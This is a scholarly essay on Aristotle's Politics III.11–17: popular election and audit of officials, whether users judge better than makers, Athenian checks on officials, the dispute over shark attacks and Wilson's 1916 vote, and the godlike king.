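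Solon reformed Athens in the early sixth century BCE, when many poor farmers had fallen into bondage for debt. He used four property classes to decide who could hold office. Members of the lowest class, the *thetes*, could attend the assembly and sit in the courts but not hold office. In II.12, Aristotle describes the powers to elect and audit officials as the least that Solon could have given the people, because without them the people would have been slaves and enemies. Some critics blamed Solon for the radical democracy that came later, in which politicians flattered the people as courtiers flatter a tyrant. Aristotle answers that Solon never intended this. He blames the growth of Athenian sea power in the fifth century, which gave poor men influence because the fleet needed rowers.

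The pooling argument explains why Aristotle gives the many powers that they can exercise together but would not let them hold office alone. A poor man on a jury adds his judgement to that of hundreds of others, but in charge of the treasury he would have only his own.

In Book VI Aristotle gives another reason for audits, which does not require the people to be wise. He recommends that all the citizens elect officials, audit them and sit on juries, while the most important offices go to men of property or ability. He says these men will rule justly because others can call them to account. He adds that nobody should be free to do whatever he likes, since nothing would then restrain the bad in every human being. By this reasoning, a jury could do some good even if it were less wise than the official it judged, as long as he behaved better because he expected to face it. This claim is more modest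 than the pooling argument and much easier to believe.

It is less certain that Solon did what Aristotle says. The evidence against it comes from the *Athenian Constitution*, a history and description of the city's institutions that ancient readers credited to Aristotle. Rhodes (2015), in *Solon in Aristotle's School*, thinks another member of the school probably wrote it. In this work, Solon has the chief officials drawn by lot from an elected shortlist, whereas in the *Politics* he leaves the existing system of election alone. Rhodes trusts the *Athenian Constitution* on this point because its author used a well-informed source with access to Solon's laws and poems, whereas Aristotle puts Solon's property classes in the wrong order. Lockwood also cites Mogens Hansen, who observes that only the *Politics* and the orator Isocrates credit Solon with giving the people the power to elect and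 audit officials. So although the passage is good evidence of what Aristotle recommended, it is poor evidence that a real city had flourished under that arrangement.

### Pure and impure food

Aristotle defends Solon's arrangement by saying that the people perceive well enough when they meet, and that they benefit the city when they mix with the better citizens (1281b34–38). He compares this to adding impure food to a small amount of pure food, which can make the whole more nourishing than the pure food alone.

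Christopher Bobonich and Hatzistavrou think this comparison conflicts with the opening argument. Aristotle first set the many against the few best and said that the many might be better, but here the better citizens are part of the mixture. If impure food doesn't nourish properly by itself, the people's judgement may not benefit the city by itself either, and it can hardly be superior to the judgement of the better citizens. Hatzistavrou treats the conflict as a reason not to use the rest of the chapter to interpret the opening argument.

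The two passages don't strictly contradict each other. Aristotle ranks the mixture above a small amount of pure food but never says how a large amount of impure food would compare. Someone could consistently believe that the many judge better than the few and that everyone together judges best. But impure food would be an odd comparison for the many in that case, because it suggests that they lack something the better citizens must supply.

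Aristotle may be thinking of a division of labour, in which the people choose and check officials and the better-off govern. He may also be thinking of the assembly, where rich and educated citizens sat among the rest. In either case, the people improve the city's decisions even if they can't outdo the few best on their own. Aristotle's opening argument claims that they can, but Solon's arrangement doesn't depend on that claim.

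### Can inferior people have power over their betters?

Aristotle then considers the objection that only doctors can judge doctors, which he answers partly by arguing that the people who use a thing can judge it. The next objection is about rank (1282a24–41). It seems strange for inferior people to control greater matters than good people do, yet the many elect and audit officials, and these are the greatest matters. Men of any age with a little property can sit in the assembly, while treasurers and generals must meet a high property requirement. A man too poor to be treasurer may therefore help to judge the treasurer.

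Aristotle replies that authority belongs to the court, the council or the assembly as a whole, and that each juror, councillor or assembly member is only a part of it. No inferior man therefore has power over a superior one. A juror who met the treasurer in the street, for example, could not fine him.

He adds that the members of these bodies together own more property than the one or few men who hold high office. Suppose 500 jurors each own property worth 1,000 drachmas, and a general owns property worth 60,000. The jurors together own 500,000 drachmas' worth, so if property qualifies people for power, the jury is better qualified than the general.

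This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the rich deserve more power because they are rich. But greater wealth doesn't necessarily make a jury wiser, so Aristotle still needs the pooling argument to show that the jury is competent. He does say that this difficulty has the same solution as the previous one.

His reply also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible when the body is wrong. Athenian jurors, unlike officials, did not have to account for what they had done, and an old juror in Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps* boasts about this.

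### Good laws above everyone

Aristotle ends the chapter by saying that its clearest conclusion is that good laws should have authority (1282b1–13). Officials, whether one or many, should decide only what the laws cannot settle precisely, because no general rule can cover every case. A law can fix the penalty for embezzlement, for example, but someone still has to decide whether a particular treasurer embezzled.

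This is consistent with what he has said about the people, because a person or body could be *kurion* in certain matters while something else had authority over them. The assembly, for example, can have the final say on who should be general and still be subject to the law. Aristotle is not defending what he regards as the worst kind of democracy, in which the multitude rules in place of the law.

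The law is only a partial safeguard, however. Aristotle admits that he has not yet explained which laws are good. He says that laws follow the constitution, so correct constitutions have just laws and corrupt ones have unjust laws. A city therefore needs a reasonably good constitution before it can rely on its laws, and the question of who should rule remains.

### How Athens checked its officials

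The people of Athens in Aristotle's day had much more power than he gives the people in this chapter, but they also had a detailed system for checking officials. The *Athenian Constitution* is the main source for that system. The Athenians chose most officials by lot. They elected military officers and a few others, including the military treasurer and the superintendent of springs, so they used elections mainly for posts that required skill. Lane (2024) points out that elections barely feature in Aristotle's list of democratic institutions in Book VI. The list does include popular juries that judge officials' accounts.

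Every official, whether elected or chosen by lot, had to pass a scrutiny (*dokimasia*) in court before taking office. The nine archons, the city's traditional chief magistrates, went first before the Council of Five Hundred, which was chosen by lot, fifty members from each tribe, and then before a court. The Council could once reject a candidate outright, but the *Athenian Constitution* says that by the time it was written, the court had the final decision.

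According to the *Athenian Constitution*, the examiners first asked the candidate for the names of his father, mother and grandfathers, and the districts they came from. They then asked about his family's shrines and tombs, and whether he treated his parents well, paid his taxes and had served on campaign. He called witnesses to support his answers, and then anyone who wished could accuse him. The members voted even if nobody accused him, in case a dishonest candidate had got rid of his accusers. The Athenians were checking whether he was a citizen in good standing, not whether he could do the job.

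In each of the ten periods of the Athenian year, the people also voted on whether the generals were doing their duty. A general who lost the vote stood trial, and he returned to his command if the jury acquitted him.

At the end of his term, an official underwent an audit (*euthynai*, literally "straightening"). It had several steps:

1. He gave his accounts to ten auditors, whom the Athenians chose by lot along with ten assistants.
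2. The auditors brought him before a jury of ordinary citizens, who could convict him of embezzlement, taking bribes or a lesser offence of unfair dealing.
3. For three days afterwards, an examiner for each tribe sat by the statue of the tribe's hero during market hours. Any citizen could give him a written charge with the accuser's name, the alleged offence and a proposed penalty.
4. If the examiner thought that the charge was sound, he passed it on. A public charge could bring the official before another jury, whose decision was final.

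An official convicted of embezzlement or bribery had to pay ten times the amount involved. For unfair dealing, he paid the assessed sum, or double if he paid late. The audit covered many people besides magistrates. Lockwood, drawing on Hansen, lists envoys, priests and the rich men who commanded warships. Each of the three senior archons picked two assistants, and even these assistants had to pass a scrutiny and give accounts.

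The auditors went through the figures and the jury decided whether the official had stolen or taken bribes, so a juror did not have to know how to command a fleet. Lockwood contrasts this with an assembly that debates naval strategy, where the voters would need technical knowledge themselves. The written charges also allowed one citizen's knowledge to reach the rest. A clerk who had seen money change hands could report it and be heard by a jury, whereas a show of hands would have counted him as one vote among hundreds.

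But an honest but incompetent official might pass such an audit, and an audit at the end of the year came too late to prevent the loss of a fleet. The people could also act without such careful procedures. In 406 BCE, after the Athenians won a sea battle at Arginusae, the assembly condemned the generals together in a single vote. The *Athenian Constitution* blames speakers who had stirred up the people's anger. It says that some of the generals had not taken part in the battle, and that others had themselves been rescued by another ship.

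## Why might the user of a thing judge it better than its maker?

Under Solon's arrangement, ordinary citizens elect officials and call them to account. One objection is that people who could not do a job themselves are not qualified to choose who does it, or to judge afterwards whether he did it well. Aristotle states this objection and gives three replies (1281b38–1282a23). One of them, the user argument, would hold even if the many gained nothing by judging together.

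### The expert's objection

The objector begins with medicine, arguing that only someone who could have cured the patient, meaning another doctor, can judge whether a doctor treated him correctly. Doctors should therefore answer to doctors, and people in every other art to their peers. In a city, this argument would rule out letting the people audit officials.

The objector then applies the same reasoning to elections. People who know geometry choose a geometer rightly, and people who can steer choose a pilot rightly. He grants that laymen have some ability to choose in some occupations, but says they never choose better than those who know. He concludes that the many should neither elect officials nor audit them.

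The argument seems easier to criticize when it is applied to elections. A passenger who has just come through a storm knows something about the pilot's work, but a passenger choosing between two unfamiliar pilots has almost no evidence to judge by. Aristotle does not separate judging past work from choosing someone for future work, perhaps because the two overlapped in practice. The Athenians could re-elect their generals, so a voter was often judging a man whose work he had already seen.

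The whole objection rests on one assumption, that judging a piece of work takes the same knowledge as doing it.

### Three kinds of doctor

Aristotle points out that "doctor" can mean three kinds of people: the ordinary practitioner, the master of the art who directs others, and the man who has studied medicine as part of his education but does not practise. Nearly every art has educated amateurs of this kind, he says, and we trust them to judge it as much as we trust the professionals. At the start of *Parts of Animals*, he says that such an education enables a man to tell whether someone has set out an account of a subject well or badly, even if he cannot tell whether it is true.

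The amateur is a counterexample to the objector's assumption, since he can judge a treatment that he could not carry out. But his example does little to support the case for the many. Studying medicine for one's own improvement took money and leisure, which an Athenian shoemaker did not have. If only educated people could judge officials, power would pass to a somewhat larger elite. The objector could accept that amateurs can judge and still maintain his objection. Aristotle mentions them halfway through the objection, before he comes to elections.

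Aristotle's next reply does concern the many, because it repeats the pooling argument. Here the many need only judge as well as the experts, since the objector then can't exclude them on grounds of competence. But the reply has all the pooling argument's difficulties.

### The house, the rudder and the feast

Aristotle says that in some arts the maker is neither the only judge of the product nor the best one. The builder is not the only person who knows about a house, and the head of the household, who uses it, judges it better. A pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter does, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

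A single householder can judge a house better than the expert who built it, because he has lived in it. The argument therefore doesn't depend on many people pooling their judgements.

Aristotle, however, limits the argument to arts whose products people can recognise as good or bad without possessing the art. House-building qualifies because anyone who spends a winter in a house finds out whether it is warm. Geometry doesn't qualify because someone who has never studied it can't find the fault in a proof by looking at it or using it. Medicine is somewhere in between, since a patient knows that his fever has gone but not whether it would have gone without treatment.

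The objector's examples were doctors, geometers and pilots, but Aristotle answers with houses, rudders and feasts. He never says which group governing belongs to, though his defence of popular audits depends on the answer. A passage in III.6 suggests what he might have said. There he argues that rule over free people is essentially for the good of the governed, as medicine is for the good of the patient. If so, the citizens are the users of government, and its product is the life they lead under it.

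Citizens can easily judge some of what a government produces. They know whether bread is expensive, whether the road to the harbour is safe and whether the courts favour the rich. They are much less likely to know whether the treasury will be empty in ten years. In the same way, a householder knows that his kitchen is dark and his roof leaks, but he may not know that a beam is rotting until it falls. Users judge better than makers only where faults show up in ordinary use, and soon enough to be fixed.

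A city also differs from a house in that no one person uses all of it. A harbour tax that costs a farmer nothing may ruin a sailor, and each can report only on his own case. Numbers therefore matter in politics, but for a different reason than in the pooling argument. A city needs reports from many users because each knows a different part of it. A majority vote is a poor way to collect these reports, because sixty tenants with warm flats can outvote forty with cold ones on whether the heating is satisfactory.

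Users also have interests of their own, and Aristotle remarks in III.9 that most people are bad judges in their own case. He is discussing how a city should share out power and honours, but the remark also applies to taxes. The sailor's interest in avoiding the harbour tax makes him a poor judge of whether he ought to pay it, even though he knows best what it costs him.

### Plato had already ranked users above makers

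Plato had argued before Aristotle that users judge best. In Book X of *The Republic*, he says that a painter who paints a bit and reins does not know what they should be like, and that even the smith and the leather-worker who make them do not know. Only the horseman who uses them does. For every object, Plato distinguishes the arts of using, making and imitating it. Whether an implement is good depends on the use for which people made it, so its user has the most experience of its qualities and must tell the maker what is wrong with it. For example, the flute-player tells the flute-maker which flutes play well, and the maker does as he is told (601c–602a).

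Plato ranks the player, maker and painter of a flute by how much they know about it. The player has knowledge, while the maker has only correct belief, which he gets by listening to the player. The painter has neither.

The *Cratylus* comes even closer to Aristotle's wording (390b–d). Socrates asks who knows whether a shuttle has the right form, the carpenter who made it or the weaver who will use it, and his companion chooses the weaver. They say the same about a lyre and its player. Like Aristotle, they also use the example of a pilot, a carpenter and a rudder, agreeing that the carpenter must make the rudder under the pilot's direction if it is to be any good.

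Aristotle uses the same comparison at the end of III.4, where he writes that practical wisdom belongs to the ruler, while a subject needs only true opinion. He compares the subject to a flute-maker and the ruler to the flute-player who uses the flute. Both the example and the ranking of knowledge above belief are Plato's. In III.11 Aristotle reverses the roles, making the officials the makers and the people they govern the users. He might defend this by saying that citizens in a free city take turns at ruling and being ruled, and so learn both sides. That defence would fit a city where office rotates better than one where the poor may never hold office.

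Aristotle's appeal to the user's judgment does not clearly refute Plato, who accepts the same principle but applies it to expert users. A horseman, a flautist and a weaver have all spent years learning to use their equipment, and the pilot is the man whom the sailors in Plato's story of the ship should have obeyed. In the *Cratylus*, the argument about shuttles and rudders concludes that the philosopher skilled in question and answer is the person fit to supervise the making of words. So for Plato, "the user knows best" means that a higher skill should direct a lower one. Aristotle's example of the rudder fits Plato's version of the principle at least as well as his own.

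Aristotle departs from Plato in his other two examples, which extend Plato's principle from skilled users to ordinary ones. Guests need no training to eat dinner, and although running a Greek household took some competence, thousands of ordinary men did it. Plato can't reply that the maker always knows best, because he has denied it himself. He has to argue that living in a city is not like living in a house, and that most citizens can't tell whether their city is doing them good.

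### The doctor and the pastry-cook

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates says that pastry-cooking is disguised as medicine and that pastry-cooks pretend to know which foods are best for the body. He says that if a doctor and a pastry-cook had to compete before children, or men with no more sense than children, over which of them understood good and bad food, the doctor would starve to death (464d–e).

Late in the dialogue the competition turns into a trial, with the doctor as defendant, the cook as prosecutor and the children as jury (521e–522a). The cook reminds the children that the doctor has cut, burned and starved them and made them drink bitter medicine, whereas the cook has given them all kinds of sweet things. If the doctor truthfully answered that he did it all for their health, the children would shout him down. Socrates is predicting his own trial, at which an Athenian jury condemned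 him to death in 399 BCE.

The children are users in Aristotle's sense, because they have eaten the pastries and swallowed the medicine. They are right that the pastries were delicious and the medicine was horrible, but they mistakenly judge food by its taste when the question was about health. Aristotle's guest may judge better than the cook whether a feast was enjoyable, but he can't tell by tasting it whether a year of such feasts would make him ill.

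The case doesn't depend entirely on childishness, although adults are not children and Aristotle does exclude any multitude that is too degraded. Medicine hurts at once and helps later, so even an intelligent adult may misjudge it. Given time, the children themselves might notice that the doctor's patients were well and the cook's best customers were ill. They would be right about the result, but they would still have to work out that the pastries had caused it.

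### Where the shoe pinches

In *The Public and Its Problems*, the American philosopher John Dewey (1927) argued that the public should be heard, against people who thought modern government too complicated for anyone but experts. The man who wears a shoe, he wrote, knows best that it pinches and where it pinches, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it. Dewey feared that experts cut off from the public would lose touch with the needs they were supposed to serve and start to look after their own interests. He thought the public must be able to judge how the experts' findings bear on its common concerns, though it need not carry out the inquiries itself.

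The shoe is a more careful example than the house, because Dewey has the wearer judge whether the shoe pinches and the shoemaker decide how to fix it. Someone must also find the cause. The shoe may pinch because the shoemaker cut it too small, because it shrank in the rain or because the wearer's foot is swollen. Judging the result, tracing its cause and choosing the remedy are therefore three separate tasks, and someone who is good at one may be bad at the others.

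In an invented example, a town council cuts a bus service to a hospital from one bus every twenty minutes to one every fifty, and in the same month a water company digs up the main road. Passengers who turn up at random used to wait ten minutes on average and ride for twenty. Now they wait twenty-five minutes on average and ride for twenty-five. They say the journey takes twenty minutes longer, and nobody is better placed to know that.

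The passengers blame the council for the whole delay. A transport planner looks at another bus route that uses the same stretch of road but kept its old timetable. Its passengers wait no longer than before, but their ride takes five minutes longer. The planner concludes that the roadworks account for five of the twenty minutes and the council's cut for the other fifteen. A passenger could easily understand this comparison, but he would be unlikely to make it while standing at his own stop.

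Choosing a remedy takes further knowledge. The council could restore the old timetable by taking buses from a school route or raising fares, or it could run smaller buses more often. The planner can estimate each option's cost and the time it would save. But she can't calculate whether a patient's fifteen minutes matter more than a pupil's, and the hospital passengers are hardly impartial. Once the council has chosen, the passengers on both routes are again best placed to say whether their journeys have improved.

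Aristotle moves from judging a house to judging officials without discussing causes, probably because a householder usually knows who built his house. Citizens often don't know who is responsible for what has happened to them. To punish the right official or re-elect a good one, they have to trace the result to someone's conduct. Athenian auditors helped with this by examining an official's accounts before the jury voted. Modern voters mostly lack such help.

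### Did voters punish a president for shark attacks?

Political scientists call voting retrospective when people vote according to how life has gone under the present government. In principle, this lets citizens who know little about policy control their rulers by judging results. But it works properly only if voters can separate what the government did from what would have happened anyway.

In *Blind Retrospection* (2016), a chapter of their book *Democracy for Realists*, Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels tested this by looking for harm that no government could have prevented. In July 1916, sharks killed four people in twelve days at the New Jersey shore and in a nearby creek. Holidaymakers stayed away, and some resorts were three-quarters empty in high season. President Woodrow Wilson, seeking re-election that November, discussed the attacks with his cabinet, but the Bureau of Fisheries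 could suggest little except killing sharks and warning bathers.

Achen and Bartels compared the four counties that depended on beach tourism with the rest of the state. They used Wilson's share of each county's vote in 1912 to predict his share in 1916, with a separate allowance for four counties near New York City that had strong party machines. They left out one of these, Essex, as a special case, leaving twenty counties. According to their equation, if Wilson had won 40 per cent in 1912, he would win about 42.5 per cent in an ordinary inland county and about 39.3 per cent in a beach county. They attributed the difference of 3.2 percentage points to the sharks, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 5.2.

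Achen and Bartels also looked at towns in Ocean County, where Wilson's vote fell by 13.3 points in four beach towns and by only half a point in ten towns just inland. They concluded that the attacks had reduced his vote by about ten points in the beach communities. For comparison, they note that Herbert Hoover lost twelve points in New Jersey because of the Great Depression.

Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, reexamined this evidence and found it much weaker. They began with all 97 fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. On average, an attack lowered the vote for the president's party by half a point in the county where it happened, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

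Fowler and Hall then ran 396 versions of the county analysis, varying the choices that Achen and Bartels had made about New Jersey, such as which counties counted as beach counties and which to leave out. The estimated loss was smaller than the original in 91 per cent of the versions, and in 74 per cent it was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The result for the towns changed more. Achen and Bartels had dropped the beach town of Sea Side Park because they thought it had split in two. Fowler and Hall found it had not, and when they put it back, the estimated loss fell from 12.8 points to 5.6. When they compared beach towns with nearby towns across all four counties, the loss disappeared.

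Their most damaging test compared coastal counties with inland ones, in much the same way, across 593 presidential contests in coastal states with no recent fatal shark attack. If the method were reliable, about 5 per cent of these comparisons should have shown a significant difference by chance. Instead, 27 per cent did, and 32 per cent showed a gap at least as large as the one in New Jersey. Voting in coastal and inland counties evidently diverges between elections for many reasons unrelated to sharks.

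Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks in general affect elections. They argued that the 1916 attacks mattered because the attacks destroyed local business and people explicitly blamed Wilson, neither of which is true of most attacks. They defended leaving out Essex by saying that its party boss had worked against Wilson in 1912, which made that year's vote a misleading baseline. They objected to treating Hudson County, with its docks and warehouses, as though it had beach tourism. They also said that Fowler and Hall had misunderstood how towns ran elections in 1916, and that correcting this mistake restored the effect.

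Some of these answers are good. A shark attack that hurts nobody's livelihood is a poor test of the theory, and not all 396 versions deserve equal weight. The reply to the test without sharks is less convincing. Achen and Bartels say that coastal areas obviously differ from inland ones, and that their critics never identify what else could have changed the Jersey Shore's vote in 1916. But four neighbouring counties have much in common besides sharks, and a single election can't show which of those things changed their votes. The shark attacks may have reduced Wilson's vote, but the evidence is too weak to support a general conclusion about voters.

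The reply also changes what the case would prove. Achen and Bartels say that people's pain rarely affects an election unless politicians or other groups turn it into a political problem. If they are right, voters who are hurt accept somebody's account of who hurt them rather than simply lashing out. The children did the same when the pastry-cook prosecuted the doctor.

Besides shark attacks, Achen and Bartels studied how droughts and wet spells affected twentieth-century presidential elections, and found that voters usually punished the party in power, though by varying amounts. They point out that Fowler and Hall do not address this finding. Achen and Bartels also cite a study by Justin Wolfers, which found that governors of oil-producing states gained and lost votes as the world price of oil changed. Oil prices are a better test than shark attacks for most purposes, because they affect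 many elections and a governor has no control over them.

But voters may have a reason to respond even to events that an official did not cause. In *Learning about Voter Rationality*, a paper in draft by 2015, Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg argue that a disaster changes what voters can learn about the people in charge. A householder learns more about his roof in a storm than in a dry summer, though nobody blames the builder for the storm. Likewise, a flood may reveal that a governor neglected the embankments, and voters who then turn against him may be right about the cause. A change in votes after a disaster therefore does not by itself prove that voters are irrational.

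Researchers have studied whether voters punish officials for a disaster itself or judge them on the relief that followed. According to *Disasters and Elections*, these studies have reached contradictory conclusions. The argument about New Jersey also continues, and *American Politics Research* published another article on the sharks, tourism and Wilson's vote, *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026).

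## What if one person is better than all the others combined?

Aristotle defends letting ordinary citizens elect and audit officials who are somewhat better than themselves. Two chapters later, he considers one person, or a group too small to make up a city, whose excellence and political capacity are beyond comparison with everyone else's (1284a3–14). He says that such a person no longer counts as part of the city and that it would be unjust to treat him as an equal. Aristotle likens him to "a God among men" and says that no law applies to him because he is himself a law.

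Aristotle returns to the man who surpasses all the others combined in III.17 (1288a15–29). He argues that it would be wrong to kill him, exile him or make him take his turn at being ruled, so everyone must obey him permanently. In III.10 Aristotle had objected that giving authority to the one best man would leave everybody else without honour. In III.17 he accepts that consequence and seems to side with Plato.

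### Lions, ears of corn and exile

Aristotle says that anyone who tried to make laws for such a man would be ridiculous and would get the answer that the lions gave the hares. In this fable by Antisthenes, a follower of Socrates, the hares demand equality in the council of the beasts. Aristotle expects his readers to know the lions' reply, which *Kingship and Philosophy in Aristotle's Best Regime* (Vander Waerdt, 1985) gives as "where are your claws and teeth?"

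The fable is awkward support for his case because it shows only that the hares can't make the lions obey. Claws and teeth make lions dangerous, not good, and Aristotle has already argued that superior force doesn't make a law just.

Greek cities often dealt with outstanding men by getting rid of them. Under ostracism, the Athenians could vote to send a man away for ten years without accusing him of any crime. Aristotle says that democracies used it against men whose wealth, friends or influence made them too powerful. He compares this to the myth in which the Argonauts left Heracles behind because he would have outmatched the rest of the crew. He also tells how the tyrant Thrasybulus sent a herald to ask another tyrant, Periander, for advice. Periander said nothing, but cut off the tallest ears of corn until the field was level. The herald reported this without understanding it, and Thrasybulus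 concluded that he should remove the leading men of his city.

According to Aristotle, oligarchies and democracies need to cut down outstanding people as much as tyrants do, and imperial powers do the same to whole cities, as Athens did to Samos, Chios and Lesbos. Even good constitutions face the problem. A painter won't give a figure a foot that is too big for it, however beautiful the foot is, and a chorus-master won't admit a man who sings louder or better than all the rest. Ostracism therefore has a kind of political justice, because it keeps the parts of a city in proportion. But Aristotle would prefer a lawgiver to arrange the city so that it never needs ostracism, and he complains that cities have used it for factional ends.

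Modern readers may find even this qualified approval troubling, since the exile need not have done anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the passage with a dispute between Fred Miller and Richard Kraut over whether Aristotle had anything like a theory of individual rights. If the common good must include the good of each citizen, it is hard to see how it could justify banishing an innocent one.

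Ostracism makes some sense against a man with too much money or too many friends, because neither makes him fit to rule. Aristotle thinks excellence is different, at least in the best city. Vander Waerdt explains that the best city exists to make its citizens good, so it would defeat its purpose by expelling a man for being too good. Other cities have other purposes, and could justly expel him to preserve their constitutions. The best city also cannot make him a subject. Aristotle compares doing so to claiming to rule over Zeus and sharing out his offices. The only course left is for everyone to obey him gladly as king for life.

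Aristotle gives the excellent man roughly the place of a solo singer. The example of the chorus-master, who turns away a singer for being better than the others, seems to count against making an exception for him, but that singer might still perform alone.

### Can one person outweigh the rest?

The pooling argument depends on comparing the many, taken together, with the few best. Riesbeck, in *Aristotle on Political Community* (2016), points out that the many can lose this comparison either because they are too slavish to govern at all or because someone among them would govern far better, even though they are quite capable of it themselves. So Aristotle is prepared to take power from people who would have used it well if there is a god-like man among them.

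Suppose first that the many judge better because their excellence adds up. If we could measure it, the godlike man might have 100 units and everyone else 80 combined. But the city doesn't have to choose between him and the others, and if he joins them, the total is 180. Riesbeck credits David Keyt with observing that the superior man would apparently have to govern better than any other group, even one that includes him. If excellence adds up, nobody can do that unless the others contribute nothing or do harm. When defending Solon's arrangement, Aristotle said that a little pure food nourishes better with impure food mixed in. By that reasoning, the city should mix the godlike man with everyone else.

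The others might do harm by outvoting the best person. In an assembly of 6,000 he would have one vote, and the 180 units of excellence in the room would be of little use if the majority ignored him. This is an objection to counting votes equally, but it doesn't show that he should rule without the others, since they might advise him and let him decide.

Aristotle avoids adding up the excellence of the rest by saying that the one man's excellence is "not comparable" with theirs. Vander Waerdt takes this to mean that it is of a different kind, so no amount of ordinary excellence adds up to it. Buekenhout (2019), in *Catching the Wren*, cites Keyt's examples from Aristotle's other works, where two musical notes are comparable in sharpness but a note and a pen are not. But in III.17 Aristotle says the man's excellence *exceeds* that of all the others, which sounds like a comparison. Buekenhout,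 following Keyt, replies that things of different kinds can still rank higher or lower.

A group may also be unable to match an ability that differs from its members' only in degree. Twenty men who can each jump one metre can't together jump a ditch four metres wide. But if practical wisdom were like jumping, the many couldn't surpass the few best either, and the pooling argument would fail. Aristotle needs the combined wisdom of the many to be able to exceed an excellent man's but never a godlike man's, and he doesn't explain why it should have that limit.

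If the many judge better because they notice different things, one person can beat them only by judging every part of a question at least as well as the citizen who judges that part best. This is conceivable in the theatre. A perfect critic would make no mistakes about any part of the play, so he could learn nothing from the five spectators who each knew one part.

One critic could judge a play better than the rest of the audience combined because he had watched the same play as they had. But citizens often know things because of where they have been. Even an excellent ruler in the council chamber can't see how many ships are in a foreign harbour or feel what a tax costs a sailor, so others have to tell him. His superior judgement could therefore defeat the many's claim to decide, but he would still depend on what they know.

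### The case against a single ruler

In III.15–16 Aristotle turns to absolute kingship (*pambasileia*), in which one man controls all the city's affairs as he wishes. Its defenders argue, as Plato's *Statesman* does, that laws are general and cannot provide for every case. They say that even in Egypt a doctor may depart from the prescribed treatment after the fourth day.

Aristotle first argues that many people, like a large quantity of water, are harder to corrupt than one, and less likely to be carried away by anger. He limits this claim to free men who keep to the law, or at least to a group in which most people are good. To the objection that many men may split into parties, whereas one man isn't divided against himself, he answers only that their character is as good as his. This doesn't settle the objection, because good people can disagree. Numbers also don't help when everyone is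 angry about the same thing, as the Athenians were when they condemned the generals of Arginusae.

The opponents also want law to rule because it has no passions. Whoever gives authority to a man "slips a beast in as well", in the translation in *Politics (Excerpts)*, since desire and anger corrupt even the best rulers. This is a good reply to Plato's comparison between rulers and doctors, because even if ruling is a skill, a skilled ruler may not use it honestly. Aristotle writes that a doctor has no reason to break the rules of his art out of friendship, since he earns his fee by curing the patient, whereas officials do many things from spite or favouritism. A patient who suspected that his enemies had bribed his doctor would rather trust the textbook. Doctors who fall ill call in other doctors because they don't trust their own judgement about themselves.

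The last of these arguments is that one person cannot easily oversee everything, which is why kings rely on their friends to watch and act for them. Homer's Agamemnon wished for ten advisers as good as Nestor. The opponents add that friends are equals, so a king who thinks his friends should share in ruling must think the same of his equals.

Buekenhout points out that Aristotle attributes these arguments to people who dispute kingship, so Aristotle need not accept them all. In III.17 he suggests that they may hold in some cases and not others. They plainly hold among people who are alike and equal, where he says one man should not be lord of all.

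The arguments about corruption, anger and passion don't apply to a truly superior ruler, because he is assumed not to have these weaknesses. But if passion corrupts even the best men, he would have to be better than the best men we know.

The argument about many eyes still applies to a man who is better than all the others combined, because even he can't be everywhere at once. But it shows only that he needs helpers. The further inference, that his friends are his equals and so should share his authority, fails because he has no equals. Buekenhout doubts that such a man could even have friends among people so far beneath him.

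Aristotle also asks whether the king's children should succeed him. If they are no better than anyone else, their succession will be harmful, but expecting a father not to hand on his power asks too much of human nature. A godlike man might refuse to do so, but he would still die and leave a city whose citizens had no practice in governing. Aristotle also suggests that a whole family might be outstanding, but that would only postpone the problem.

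### How would anyone recognise him?

Aristotle treats such a person as possible but does not expect one to appear. He associates kingship with a time when cities were small and had few outstanding men. In VII.14 (1332b16–27), he says that it would be better to have permanent rulers if they differed from other people as gods and heroes do, but that this is "not easy to assume" (Buekenhout's translation). So in his own best city the citizens take turns ruling. Vander Waerdt connects the godlike king with a passage in the *Nicomachean Ethics* about superhuman excellence. Aristotle considers this excellence very rare and illustrates it with Priam's remark in Homer that his son Hector seemed to be the child of a god.

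The passage in VII.14 also comes closest to giving a test for such superiority. The rulers must surpass the ruled first in body and then in soul, so that their superiority is "indisputable and evident" to their subjects. Superior bodies are easy to recognise, but they are a poor guide to the soul. In III.12 Aristotle says that nobody deserves office for his height or complexion, and in Book I he admits that beauty of soul is harder to see than beauty of body.

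The people would therefore have to judge the man's soul, which brings back the objection that only doctors can judge doctors. If that objection were sound, only a godlike man could recognise another. The user argument suggests that ordinary people could judge him by his results. But the results of government take years to appear, and a king for life has his power before anyone can see them. The people might try him first in a lower office, as the Athenians did when they re-elected successful generals, but that would only show them he was a good general, not that he was better at everything than all of them together.

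The rarer such a man is, the more likely citizens are to be wrong when they think they have found him. Imagine a thousand men who each claim to be the godlike king, of whom one is telling the truth. Even if the citizens always accept the real king and are fooled by only one impostor in a hundred, they will accept about ten impostors, so a man they accept has only about one chance in eleven of being genuine. Rejecting the real king would deprive them of a very good government, but accepting an impostor would give them a ruler above the law whom they have promised to obey for life.

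Aristotle's standard gives some protection, since a man whose superiority is still disputed should not be king. But agreement doesn't prove that a man is superior. In III.14 Aristotle mentions that the people of Mytilene chose Pittacus as their ruler, and that the poet Alcaeus reproached them for making him tyrant "with one voice". Alcaeus was hardly impartial, since he was a leader of the exiles whom Pittacus was elected to fight, but he saw that a crowd's unanimous praise could be a reason for alarm.

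The citizens could also protect themselves by keeping enough power to remove a king who disappointed them. Aristotle recommends something like this for a king who rules under law. He says the king's guards should be stronger than any individual or small group but weaker than the people. He doesn't extend this advice to the godlike man, though it would be most useful there, because the people would have risked so much on their judgement of him.

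### An ideal, a limiting case or a warning?

Scholars disagree about why Aristotle included this man. Buekenhout finds the idea in five passages of the *Politics*, so it was probably more than a passing thought. Yet it conflicts with Aristotle's usual view of a city as a community of free and equal people who take turns ruling and being ruled.

Vander Waerdt thinks Aristotle sincerely preferred kingship, if the right king could be found. In the best city, citizens find their happiness in leisure, which they spend on music, poetry and thought. Politics takes them away from it, and a king who governed for them would free them from that work. Plato's philosopher-kings would rather do philosophy and must be compelled to rule, but Aristotle's king rules willingly because he has a heroic excellence that he exercises in great public deeds.

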